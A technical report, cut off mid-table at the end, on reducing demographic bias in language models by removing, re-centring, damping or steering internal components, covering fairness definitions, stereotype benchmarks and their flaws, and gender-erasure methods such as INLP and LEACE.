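# Reducing demographic bias by editing a trained model: removing versus reweighting its internal components

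## What it means to remove or reweight part of a model

Language models learn from human writing and pick up its associations between social groups and jobs, abilities or prospects. Most research on the topic uses "demographic bias" to mean a difference in a model's output when the only change in the input is the group to which a person seems to belong. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) covers methods for reducing this bias by changing the training data, the training procedure, the inside of a finished model or its outputs. This report is about changing the inside of a finished model, which involves finding the part that seems to carry the bias, then deleting it (removing) or changing how much it counts (reweighting).

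In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several models real résumés, varied only the signals of the candidate's race and gender, and asked for a yes-or-no decision on whether to interview the candidate. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, changed its decision on 63 résumés when only those signals changed. Its interview rate was 10 to 11% higher for Black and for female candidates, and its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of the 63 cases.

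The bias does not always run in that direction, and some tests find none. Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for advice about named people. Its price estimates for a purchase differed between a Hunter Becker and a Jamal Washington, and its answers tended to disadvantage people whose names suggested they were Black. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, made a similar swap in medical cases given to 17 models. None of their 1,386 comparisons between patients was statistically significant after correction, though the test was less precise for opioid decisions than for pain ratings. A gap in one task is therefore weak evidence of a gap in another, and an edit makes sense only for a gap that somebody has measured.

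The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to discriminate. When Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions in simple tests, the gaps between demographic groups nearly vanished. But when they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12% in interview rates appeared despite the same instructions. Retraining changes the model itself, but it takes more computing power and data, typically examples that people have labelled for bias, as Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*. It can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities unrelated to the change.

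Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare these options in *From Weights to Activations* and rate edits to a model's internal values as efficient, well targeted and easy to undo. They base these ratings on earlier papers rather than a new experiment, and they caution that models often store several concepts in overlapping form, so an edit aimed at one may disturb others.

### The parts that an edit can target

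Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network that splits text into words or pieces of words, turns each piece into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The basic version of GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has twelve layers. The list of numbers for each piece of text at a given layer is called an activation. Each layer computes something from the activations and adds the result back to them, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every part of the model reads from the stream and writes to it, so a change in layer 5 can affect everything in later layers.

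Attention heads move information between word positions. For each word the model processes, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that word and all earlier ones. It then adds a mix of information from those words, in proportion to their weights, to the current word's activation. In models such as BERT, which read a whole sentence at once, later words get weights too. In a sentence about Jamal and his loan, a head may carry information from "Jamal" to "his", which can include whatever the model associates with the name. GPT-2 has 144 heads, twelve per layer.

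The other main part of a layer, the feed-forward block, works on one word position at a time. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, passes the result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers that enter the second matrix are the values of the neurons. Each neuron has its own column of weights in that matrix, and it adds its value times that column to the residual stream.

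According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Ostermann and colleagues review, models encode many concepts as directions in the space of activations, so a concept need not be located in any single head or neuron. The usual way to find such a direction is to average the activations over texts about one group and subtract the average over texts about the other. Projecting a new activation onto that direction gives a single number that measures how far the activation leans toward one group or the other. Several directions span a subspace. The hypothesis is an approximation that may not hold for every concept or layer, but editing methods only need it to hold well enough where they intervene.

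Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to find directions without choosing a concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of learned directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Someone who finds a feature that is active on mentions of women, for example, can scale it or switch it off. Features have a mixed record as tools for changing behaviour. Ostermann and colleagues cite one evaluation in which they did worse than the plain difference of averages, and a later paper that improved the results by selecting features more carefully.

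An engineer can make any of these edits at run time or in the weights, the fixed numbers that training leaves behind. A run-time edit uses extra code to alter the activation during each computation, and removing the code restores the old model. A weight edit changes the stored model itself, but it can produce identical results. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, delete a direction r of length one by replacing an activation x with x − rrᵀx, and they point out that applying the same operation to the weight matrices adds no computation at run time. If x = Wh, one stores W − rrᵀW in place of W. Adding a fixed vector is simpler still, since it amounts to changing the constant b in a layer of the form Wh + b, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Steering Works*.

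Weight updates in general correspond less closely to activation edits. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that the two are equivalent only to first order, that is, for small changes.

### One formula for the operators

Papers write their edits in different symbols, which hides how closely related the edits are. Most of them fit one expression:

x′ = x − (1 − λ)P(x − c)

This notation is meant for comparing methods, and no single paper uses it. The value before the edit is x, the value after it is x′, and P selects the targeted part. For a whole attention head, P keeps the head's entire output; for a neuron, it keeps that neuron's value and sets the rest to zero; for a direction u of length one, it is the projection uuᵀ. The edit moves the targeted part toward a reference point c, and λ is the share of the distance from c that remains. A sparse-autoencoder feature fits this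 notation only loosely because its strength is computed by a non-linear step, but one can treat Px as the feature's contribution and set c to zero.

Suppose a model has a direction for gender, and texts about group A have an average value of 3 along it while texts about group B have an average of 1. The formula changes any value a along that direction to c + λ(a − c). Every row of the table follows from this except the last, steering, which adds a fixed amount to the value a.

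| Operator | Setting | Group A | Group B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | λ = 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Removal | λ = 0, c = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Re-centring | λ = 0, c = 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Damping | λ = 0.5, c = 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Amplification | λ = 2, c = 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Steering | α = −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Removal sets the targeted part to zero. Re-centring also removes the difference between the groups, but sets both to a neutral value between them. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) introduced it as affine concept editing in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. They object to removal because it treats the zero vector as the default, where a concept is absent, although typical activations often lie far from zero and most behaviours are typically present to some degree.

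Their own reference point was the average over examples that lacked the behaviour they were editing. That choice makes little sense for demographic groups, since neither group is the absence of the other. Karvonen and Marks therefore use the midpoint between the two groups. They project each group's average activation onto the direction u, average the two projections to get a target b, and replace each activation v with v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v, u⟩ is the scalar projection of v onto u. This is the common formula with λ = 0 and c at the midpoint.

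Reweighting multiplies a component's value by a factor λ, which damps the component if λ is below one and amplifies it if λ is above one. Pan and colleagues use the simplest form of amplification, multiplying the value of each chosen neuron by λ at run time and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

Steering uses a different formula, x′ = x + αv, where v is a fixed vector and α sets its strength. It adds the same amount to every activation. In the table, where v has length one and points along the gender direction, steering moves both groups down by 1, so the gap between them stays at 2. This shift can still change the model's behaviour if later layers respond to the level of the value, for example when it crosses a threshold, but it doesn't make the two groups more alike at that point in the model.

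If the edited activation is the output of a linear step, any edit in the λ family can be built into that step's weights. For x = Wh + b, the edit replaces W with (I − (1 − λ)P)W and b with (I − (1 − λ)P)b + (1 − λ)Pc, where I is the identity matrix. Re-centring differs from removal only in the added constant term, (1 − λ)Pc.

### What the formula predicts

The edit multiplies the gap between the groups by λ, regardless of the reference point c. It also moves the average from 2 to c + λ(2 − c), which depends on both λ and c. This suggests a two-part hypothesis for the cases to test. The remaining bias should depend on how much of the gap survives, so removal and re-centring should reduce bias equally well, and damping should leave some behind. The damage should depend on how far the edit pushes values from the range that later layers received in training, so removal should do more harm than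 re-centring.

The second part has considerable indirect support. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for a component's output, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) traces the harm to the residual stream, where zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later components inputs outside their usual range. Replacing the component's output with its average is much less likely to do this.

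The best measurements come from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which splits the harm from overwriting a component into "deletion", the loss of information the component carried about the text, and "spoofing", the misleading effect of the value that replaces it. Li and Janson searched for the constant that did the least harm when GPT-2 finished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the loss that zero caused, and 33.0% of the loss that the component's average output caused. Every constant deletes the same information, so roughly nine tenths of the harm from zeroing a typical component came from spoofing. The average was much better than zero but still far worse than the best constant, which is a reason not to expect re-centring to be harmless.

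There is also limited direct evidence. Karvonen and Marks first tried simply removing race and gender directions. This worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but Gemma-3, a later family of Google models, could no longer give valid answers. That was one reason they switched to re-centring. A model that can't give valid answers may also show no gap between groups, so a bias score needs an accompanying check on fluency, such as perplexity (how badly the model predicts ordinary text).

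An older result on image classifiers conflicts with this. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average, possibly because many units in such networks output zero on most images. If that is right, a replacement value should be close to the values a component commonly outputs, and whether zero is close varies from component to component.

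Amplification and steering carry their own risk because their strength has no upper limit. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of several kinds of intervention, from added vectors to small weight updates, and found the same pattern in each. The target behaviour at first grew roughly in proportion to the strength, then levelled off. The model's ability to produce coherent, relevant text was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength increased in either direction. They attribute this decline to activations leaving the region familiar from training, but this is an assumption of their model that fits their curves, and they did not observe it directly.

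Removal and re-centring both erase the variation among individual texts, whose values scatter around the averages of 3 and 1. If the same direction helps the model choose between "he" and "she" for a person whose gender the text has stated, the model loses that help too. Damping keeps it, but also keeps the group information. After damping, a cut-off at 1 separates 1.5 from 0.5 as cleanly as a cut-off at 2 separated 3 from 1. A later layer with a large enough weight on the direction could fully restore the original difference.

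The formula also describes only the point in the model where the edit is made. The output can still differ between groups when the gap at that point is zero, because the model may hold the same information about a person in other directions or infer it again in a later layer from the remaining words. The arithmetic is also relevant to bias only if the component carries the group difference. Pan and colleagues, for example, report that amplification reduces bias, although it doubles the gap in the table. They amplify neurons that help the model recognise a statement as biased, and these neurons need not encode which group a person belongs to.

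### Where to edit and how to edit

Every method therefore involves choosing which components to edit, called localisation, and what to do to them, called the operator. Ma and colleagues keep these choices separate. They score each head or neuron on prompts with names from each group, pick the components that rank high for the minority group but not for the majority group, and set those to zero. One could keep their scoring but set the chosen components to a midpoint value or halve them instead.

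Published comparisons often vary both the choice of components and the way of editing them. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (Jahan, 2026) compares two methods that zero whole heads with a third, ROBIN, which subtracts only a four-dimensional subspace from each head's output and ranks the heads by a different score. The difference in ranking probably matters little here, because the three methods' top-20 lists share 15 to 20 heads within each model. Jahan argues on that basis that ranking alone is unlikely to explain the results. Applying both kinds of edit to the same list of heads would isolate the effect of the edit.

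In other studies, the choice of which components to edit is harder to separate from the choice of how to edit them. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* acknowledges that its gains combine a new place to intervene with a new policy for intervening, and that its results do not fully separate the two. Pan and colleagues compare their amplified neurons with a method that eliminates neurons linked to biased behaviour, so both the neurons and the operation differ. A better score could come from strengthening neurons instead of deleting them, or from choosing better neurons.

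## How fairness and fluency are measured after an edit

An edit can also improve a model's fairness score by damaging the model. Whether the score can distinguish a damaged model from a fairer one depends on the definition of fairness it uses, and the common definitions conflict.

### Definitions of fair treatment

Consider a model that answers yes or no about people from two groups. Let A be a person's group (0 or 1), Y the correct answer and Ŷ the model's answer. Demographic parity requires the model to say yes equally often in both groups:

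P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The gaps in interview rates that Karvonen and Marks measured are departures from parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to it as a standard. An employer could satisfy parity by inviting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups differ in how many people are qualified, parity rules out even a perfectly accurate model. They propose equalised odds, which compares only people with the same correct answer:

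P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The two criteria give different results for the hypothetical decisions below. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 60 qualified in group A and 20 in group B.

| Rule | Group | Invited | Qualified people invited | Unqualified people invited | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | A | 60 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0 |
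| Accurate | B | 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0 |
| Equal numbers | A | 40 | 40 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 20 |
| Equal numbers | B | 40 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 20 |
| Invite nobody | A | 0 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| Invite nobody | B | 0 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 |

The accurate rule satisfies equalised odds but fails parity. Inviting equal numbers satisfies parity but fails equalised odds, because a qualified applicant is certain to be invited in group B but has only a two-in-three chance in group A. Inviting nobody satisfies both criteria. Hardt and colleagues point out that a constant answer always meets equalised odds, so a model that answers "no" to every question after an edit would pass.

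*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The definition needs a causal model because belonging to another group could have changed other facts about the person too. In the paper's example, an insurer charges more for red cars, which people of one race prefer, but those people have no more accidents than others. The insurer's prices are unfair by this definition even though it never looks at race.

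For text, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, use a narrower version. They swap one identity word for another and require the model's score f to stay within a small tolerance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

One classifier that Garg and colleagues describe rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. Their test swaps one identity term for another and checks whether the score changes. Because the rest of the text stays the same, the test can miss a penalty on other features that correlate with a group. Some swaps should change the score, since "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so Garg and colleagues exclude swaps where the right answer changes. A classifier that gives every sentence the same score also passes the test, even though it can't tell toxic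 sentences from harmless ones.

### What parity costs when the groups differ

Parity has a minimum price in accuracy, which Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out. Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates, the shares of each group for whom the correct answer is yes, and let q be the rate at which the model says yes to both. If 60% of a group should get a yes and only 40% do, at least 20% of the decisions about that group are wrong. In general, the error rate of group 0 is at least |p₀ − q| and that of group 1 is at least |p₁ − q|. Adding the two and applying the triangle inequality gives

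e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

With base rates of 60% and 20%, if an edited model satisfies parity, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 40 percentage points, whatever the editing method. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 20% or more. The equal-numbers rule in the table reaches this minimum, with an error rate of 20% for each group. If parity is only partial and the model's yes rates still differ by some gap, then by the same argument the minimum sum is |p₀ − p₁| minus that gap.

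The bound is zero when the base rates are equal. An experimenter who submits the same résumés under different names makes them equal by design, so parity doesn't require any loss of accuracy in such a test. If accuracy falls there after an edit, damage to the model is a more likely explanation than the parity requirement.

"Error" here also means disagreement with the recorded answer, which may be biased. Kusner and colleagues give the example of arrest records, which partly reflect where police patrol. A model that disagrees with such records may be more accurate about crime than the bound implies.

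### The stereotype benchmarks

Many studies of edits use models that complete text rather than make decisions about people. These studies usually measure stereotype preference, which is how often the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a contrasting one.

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, collected 16,995 such items on gender, profession, race and religion. One item is "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft", "determined" and "fish". The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype ("soft") to the anti-stereotype ("determined"), and the ideal is 50. The language-modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one ("fish"), and the ideal is 100. The two combine into the idealised context association test score:

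ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine types of bias. Each pair varies the group and keeps the description fixed. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) quotes a pair in which either "Julius" or "Tom" "was the first prisoner to be shown to his new cell". The score is again the percentage of pairs on which the model prefers the more stereotyped sentence, with 50 as the ideal. The original method scored the rest of the sentence given the name, so that a common name would not raise the sentence's score just by being common. *MABEL* (2022) cites evidence that this calculation was error-prone and instead compares the probabilities of the words that differ. This method does not correct for common names, and CrowS-Pairs scores from papers that use different methods may not be comparable.

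WinoBias tests whether a system links a pronoun to the right person. In one example, a labourer persuades a clerk to give up because "he" (or "she", in the other version) "was stronger". The original score is the difference in accuracy between sentences that match an occupation's gender stereotype and sentences that contradict it.

Studies of edits may score the same sentences differently. Jahan swaps the pronoun and averages the absolute difference between the probabilities of the two versions, regardless of which one fits the stereotype. This gap shrinks when both pronouns become less likely, even if their ratio stays the same. For example, if "he" has a probability of 50% and "she" 30%, the gap is 20 points. An edit that makes both pronouns ten times less likely lowers the probabilities to 5% and 3%, and the gap to 2 points. In a model like GPT-2, the score also uses only the words before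 the pronoun. In the labourer sentence, "was stronger" comes after the pronoun, so the gap doesn't measure whether the model links the pronoun to the right person.

BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reproduces one in which two men arrive at a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair. The question is who could not understand the discussion, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information. The other half of BBQ's questions do supply the information, to test whether a stereotype overrides it. They also help detect a model that always answers "not enough information", since it would get every ambiguous question right and all the others wrong.

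### How a damaged model can look fair

A model that chooses at random has an SS of 50, the same as an ideal model. Its LMS is also 50, and so is its ICAT. The combined score does therefore penalise complete failure, but it is much less sensitive to partial damage. Suppose an edit takes a model from LMS 90 and SS 60 to LMS 70 and SS 50:

Before: 90 × 40/50 = 72

After: 70 × 50/50 = 70

The edited model picks nonsense in 30% of comparisons, up from 10%, and has lost half its advantage over guessing. LMS falls by 20 points, but ICAT falls by only 2. If LMS had fallen only to 72, ICAT would not have changed. ICAT multiplies its two parts, so a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. At an LMS of 90, each point SS moves toward 50 adds 1.8 points to ICAT.

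This has happened with real, unedited models. On StereoSet's development items, RoBERTa-base had an LMS of 69.0 and an SS of 49.9, for an ICAT of 68.8. GPT2-large was far better at recognising sensible text, with an LMS of 88.9, but its SS of 61.9 reduced its ICAT to 67.8. On the larger test set, GPT2-large's ICAT was 3 points higher than RoBERTa-base's. For the single word "mother", a combination of three models had an LMS of 97.2 but an SS of 77.8, so its ICAT was 43.2, lower than that of a model that guesses at random.

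Damage of any kind probably also lowers SS, which makes the model look less biased. Nadeem and colleagues found a strong correlation between LMS and SS, with better language models showing more stereotype preference. This evidence is only suggestive, because they compared separate models and did not edit any.

How much ICAT penalizes guessing also depends on the version used. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) treats each item as a single choice among three options. A random model would then pick a meaningful option two thirds of the time and score about 67, compared with 50 in the original version.

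### Measures of fluency and knowledge

Most edit studies report a separate measure of damage, and the usual one is perplexity. For a text of N words or word pieces w₁ to w_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(wₜ | earlier words))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Models like BERT don't predict text in order, so they need a substitute, pseudo-perplexity. Jahan hides 15% of the words in a text, has the model predict them, and applies the same kind of average. The two numbers come from different tasks, so they can't be meaningfully compared.

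Average loss and perplexity are computed over all words, so they barely change when an edit harms predictions for only a few. Suppose one word in 200 is a pronoun whose gender the text has already settled, and an edit halves the probability of the correct one. The average loss rises by log 2 / 200, or about 0.0035, and a perplexity of 20 becomes 20.07. Few readers would notice that change in a results table, even though the model has become much worse at using "she" for someone's sister. Perplexity also scores each word given preceding text that people wrote, so it can miss a model that becomes incoherent when continuing its own output.

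MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%. MMLU can reveal lost knowledge that barely affects perplexity, but it only requires a model to choose among given answers. A model could keep its score and still write badly or misuse pronouns, which few exam questions depend on. Stereotype scores can also miss damage. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) reports that benchmarks for gender bias can hide a loss of factual gender knowledge after an edit to neurons.

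### Whether the benchmarks measure stereotypes

Blodgett and colleagues give strong reasons to doubt that a score of 50 reliably means "no stereotypes", which makes the damage problem harder to handle. They checked samples of 100 pairs from each benchmark for faults, ranging from typing errors to pairs that contain no stereotype. One StereoSet item meant to be about race begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon.

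| Benchmark | Pairs with no fault | No fault, or only faults of language and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, one sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, two sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, solvable by syntax | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 22% | 28% |

The percentages depend on the judgement of four of the paper's authors and on a strict list of faults. But more than 90% of the CrowS-Pairs sample has a deeper problem even if we ignore errors that a copy editor could fix.

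Some faults in benchmark items only add noise, but others move a competent model's score away from the ideal of 50. In a StereoSet item that Nadeem and colleagues themselves call potentially problematic, a chef makes "delicious" food (the stereotype) or "disgusting" food (the anti-stereotype). A model that predicts text about chefs well will rate "delicious" as more likely, and the benchmark counts this as bias. In a CrowS-Pairs item, one sentence says Vince is poor and the other says he is rich, but both continue "so he had very little money", which makes sense only if he is poor. An edit that makes the model worse at predicting such sentences can bring its score closer to 50.

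Blodgett and colleagues also question whether 50 is the right target, since nobody balanced the pairs so that an unbiased model would get that score. An average near 50 can hide opposite preferences. For example, the model combination that scored 77.8 for "mother" scored 46.6 for "Muslim". Ranking the sentences also doesn't measure how likely the model is to write either one, which matters because some stereotypes are so demeaning that a model should give them a low probability whichever group they mention.

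Neither StereoSet nor CrowS-Pairs includes a test of statistical significance. If the pairs were independent, a stereotype score (SS) near 50 would have a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points on all 1,508 pairs in CrowS-Pairs, and almost 10 points on a subset of 100. Comparing a model before and after an edit on the same items can be more precise if the study analyses the changes item by item.

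### When groups should get different answers

All the measures so far reward a model for treating groups the same, except that equalised odds allows for real differences between them. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 also reward identical treatment. But giving the same answer for every group is sometimes wrong. For example, the US military draft applies only to men, and a shop that bans headwear can refuse a baseball cap but may have to accommodate a hijab.

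Their name for recognising such cases is difference awareness. They wrote eight benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions where the right answer singles out one group and 1,000 where it treats both alike. The main score, DiffAware, is the share of correct answers to the first 1,000. A second score, CtxtAware, guards against models that see differences everywhere:

CtxtAware = correct answers that single out a group / (those answers + answers that single out a group when both should be treated alike)

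Guessing gives about one third on each score, and a model that always treats the groups alike gets zero on DiffAware. DiffAware is one of the few fairness measures that such a model fails.

Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on BBQ and another standard benchmark, but rarely above 0.75 on the new benchmarks. Telling models to be unbiased lowered their DiffAware scores in almost every test. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to "neither" when asked to be fair. Models with higher MMLU scores did better on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware, so a stable MMLU score after an edit would not show that the model had kept its difference awareness.

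In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of seven open models using questions on affirmative action, such as whether one group needs extra help to enter a given occupation. They ran each model twice on every question, once with a correct label for the kind of treatment the question called for (equal or different) and once with the opposite label. They then switched off the 100 neurons in each layer whose values had shifted most toward the correct label.

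Where different treatment was right, switching off the selected neurons lowered DiffAware by an average of 14.2 percentage points, or 17.11% of its original value. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points. Where equal treatment was right, the share of correct answers fell by 20.4 points (34.89%), compared with 0.4 points for random neurons. A benchmark on which equal treatment is always correct would not detect the loss of difference awareness.

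These numbers make the experiment look closer to a usable edit than it is. Zhang and colleagues chose new neurons for every question and supplied the correct label each time, which nobody could do in a deployed model. Some of the neurons may also carry the label from the prompt and have little to do with how the model judges fairness.

The same study shows that DiffAware can mislead when reported alone. Zhang and colleagues tried a two-step prompt in which the model first decides whether group membership matters and then answers. On the affirmative-action questions, this raised the DiffAware of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, from 51.4% to 86.6%, but lowered its accuracy over all the questions from 64.6% to 50.0%. Half the questions call for equal treatment, so its accuracy on those must have dropped from about 78% to 13%, which suggests the prompt mostly made the model single out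 a group whether or not it should.

### Evidence for a claim of reduced bias

The most direct way to rule out general damage as the cause of a lower bias score would be a control edit that harms the model equally. A researcher could alter random components until perplexity rises as much as it did under the real edit, then check whether the bias score falls as far. If it does, targeting specific components had no added benefit. Zhang and colleagues' control instead matches the number of neurons edited. This is easier to arrange but is a weaker test, because randomly chosen neurons may matter less to the model in general.

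A study should also report the parts of each score. SS means little without LMS, and a probability gap means little without the two probabilities behind it. Results on BBQ and DiffAware should include the questions that detect whether a model tends to give the same kind of answer regardless of the question. Studies should also report discarded answers. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both score only the answers they can read as a valid choice. This matters little for unedited models, which Wang and colleagues found rarely refuse, but damage from an edit may show up in the unreadable answers.

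Perplexity and MMLU are too broad to check the knowledge that an edit is most likely to damage. Testing an edit to a gender direction requires sentences in which the text has already established someone's gender, and testing an edit meant for hiring or legal work requires questions on which the law distinguishes between groups. The bias test should use items that weren't used to choose the components, since an edit fitted to particular sentences may do little to reduce bias in others.

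A fairness result applies only to the task tested. Jahan acknowledges that a smaller WinoBias gap does not show that outputs are fairer in realistic use, nor does it rule out new disparities elsewhere. An edit could fail in realistic settings, as the anti-discrimination instructions in Karvonen and Marks's study did.

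## Erasing gender from text representations

The first attempts to delete gender from text representations used word vectors, which are simpler than transformers. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers, often 300, that a program learns for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. Later work used Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labeled with the subject's gender and one of 28 occupations. A classifier predicts the occupation from the text, and researchers check whether it does this equally well for women and men. In both settings, researchers try to make gender unrecoverable from the representations so that downstream models can't use it.

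### A single gender direction

Arithmetic on word vectors can solve analogies. For example, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that, in vectors trained on Google News articles, the difference between "man" and "woman" is also close to the difference between "computer programmer" and "homemaker".

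Their remedy starts from pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". The gender direction is the main direction shared by the differences between the words in each pair, and occupations such as "nurse" and "captain" lie near opposite ends of it. For words that are neutral by definition, the edit sets the value along this direction to zero, so that "nurse" is as close to "he" as to "she". It leaves words like "brother" unchanged because gender is part of their meaning.

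Bolukbasi and colleagues already knew that bias could also be indirect. For example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", possibly because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two debiasing methods and concluded that both mostly hide the bias. The distances between neutralised words still reflect it, so a word's earlier gender association can be inferred from the words closest to it.

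### Removing one classifier's direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, stopped choosing gender directions by hand. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), finds them by training classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its guess depends on wᵀx, where x is the vector and w the classifier's weights.
2. Replace each x with x − w(wᵀx)/(wᵀw). This projects the data onto the nullspace of w, the set of vectors for which wᵀx is zero, so the classifier now gives everyone the same answer.
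3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. It often still beats guessing, because other directions also correlate with gender.
4. Project again, and repeat until no new classifier beats guessing. The result of all the rounds is a single projection.

Each new w is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so with two groups, n rounds remove at most n dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. They took the 7,500 words that leaned most male along the he–she direction, the 7,500 that leaned most female and 7,500 neutral ones. At first, a linear classifier could tell the male words from the female words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions reduced accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked ones reduced it only to 80.7%.

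But a small neural network, which isn't limited to straight boundaries, still recovered gender 85.0% of the time. Gonen and Goldberg's objection also still partly applied, because the correlation between an occupation's original gender lean and that of its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that INLP's many rounds are unnecessary for protecting against linear classifiers. They projected out only the direction that joins the two groups' averages. This single projection gave about as much protection as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' neighbourhoods less, although INLP scored better on a test of associations between names and stereotyped topics.

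### LEACE: equal averages with the least change

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why one step is enough. They call a representation linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no predictor of the form b + Wx achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include the usual training losses. They proved that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when the groups have the same mean representation.

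If the groups have the same mean representation, a linear predictor with a convex loss does no better than one that gives everybody the same answer. This is because the average loss over a group is at least the loss of the group's average prediction, which for a linear predictor is the prediction at the group's mean. Conversely, if the means differ, adjusting the best constant prediction slightly along the difference between them lowers the cross-entropy loss.

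Many edits make the means equal, including one that sets every representation to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that minimises the average squared distance between the old and new representations:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. The matrix W "whitens" the data, which means that it rescales them to vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ undoes this. P projects onto the part of the whitened data that correlates with gender. For two groups whose means differ by δ, and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

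r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

LEACE moves every point along δ by an amount proportional to the best linear estimate of the person's gender. It is thus a form of re-centring that uses the overall mean as the reference point and a slanted projection instead of a perpendicular one.

"Least change" means the least on average over the data, and only among edits that multiply the representation by a matrix and add a constant. Within those limits, the same formula is optimal for any distance that comes from an inner product, such as one that gives some dimensions more weight than others. The formula doesn't guarantee the least change in what a model does with the representation.

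A two-dimensional example, adapted from one by Belrose and colleagues, shows the difference from earlier methods. Suppose biographies of women in medicine, men in medicine, women in law and men in law are equally common, and each biography is represented by two numbers. The first is t, which is 1 for medicine and −1 for law. The second is t + g, where g is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man.

| Biography | Original | One INLP round | Perpendicular projection | LEACE |
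|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, medicine | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
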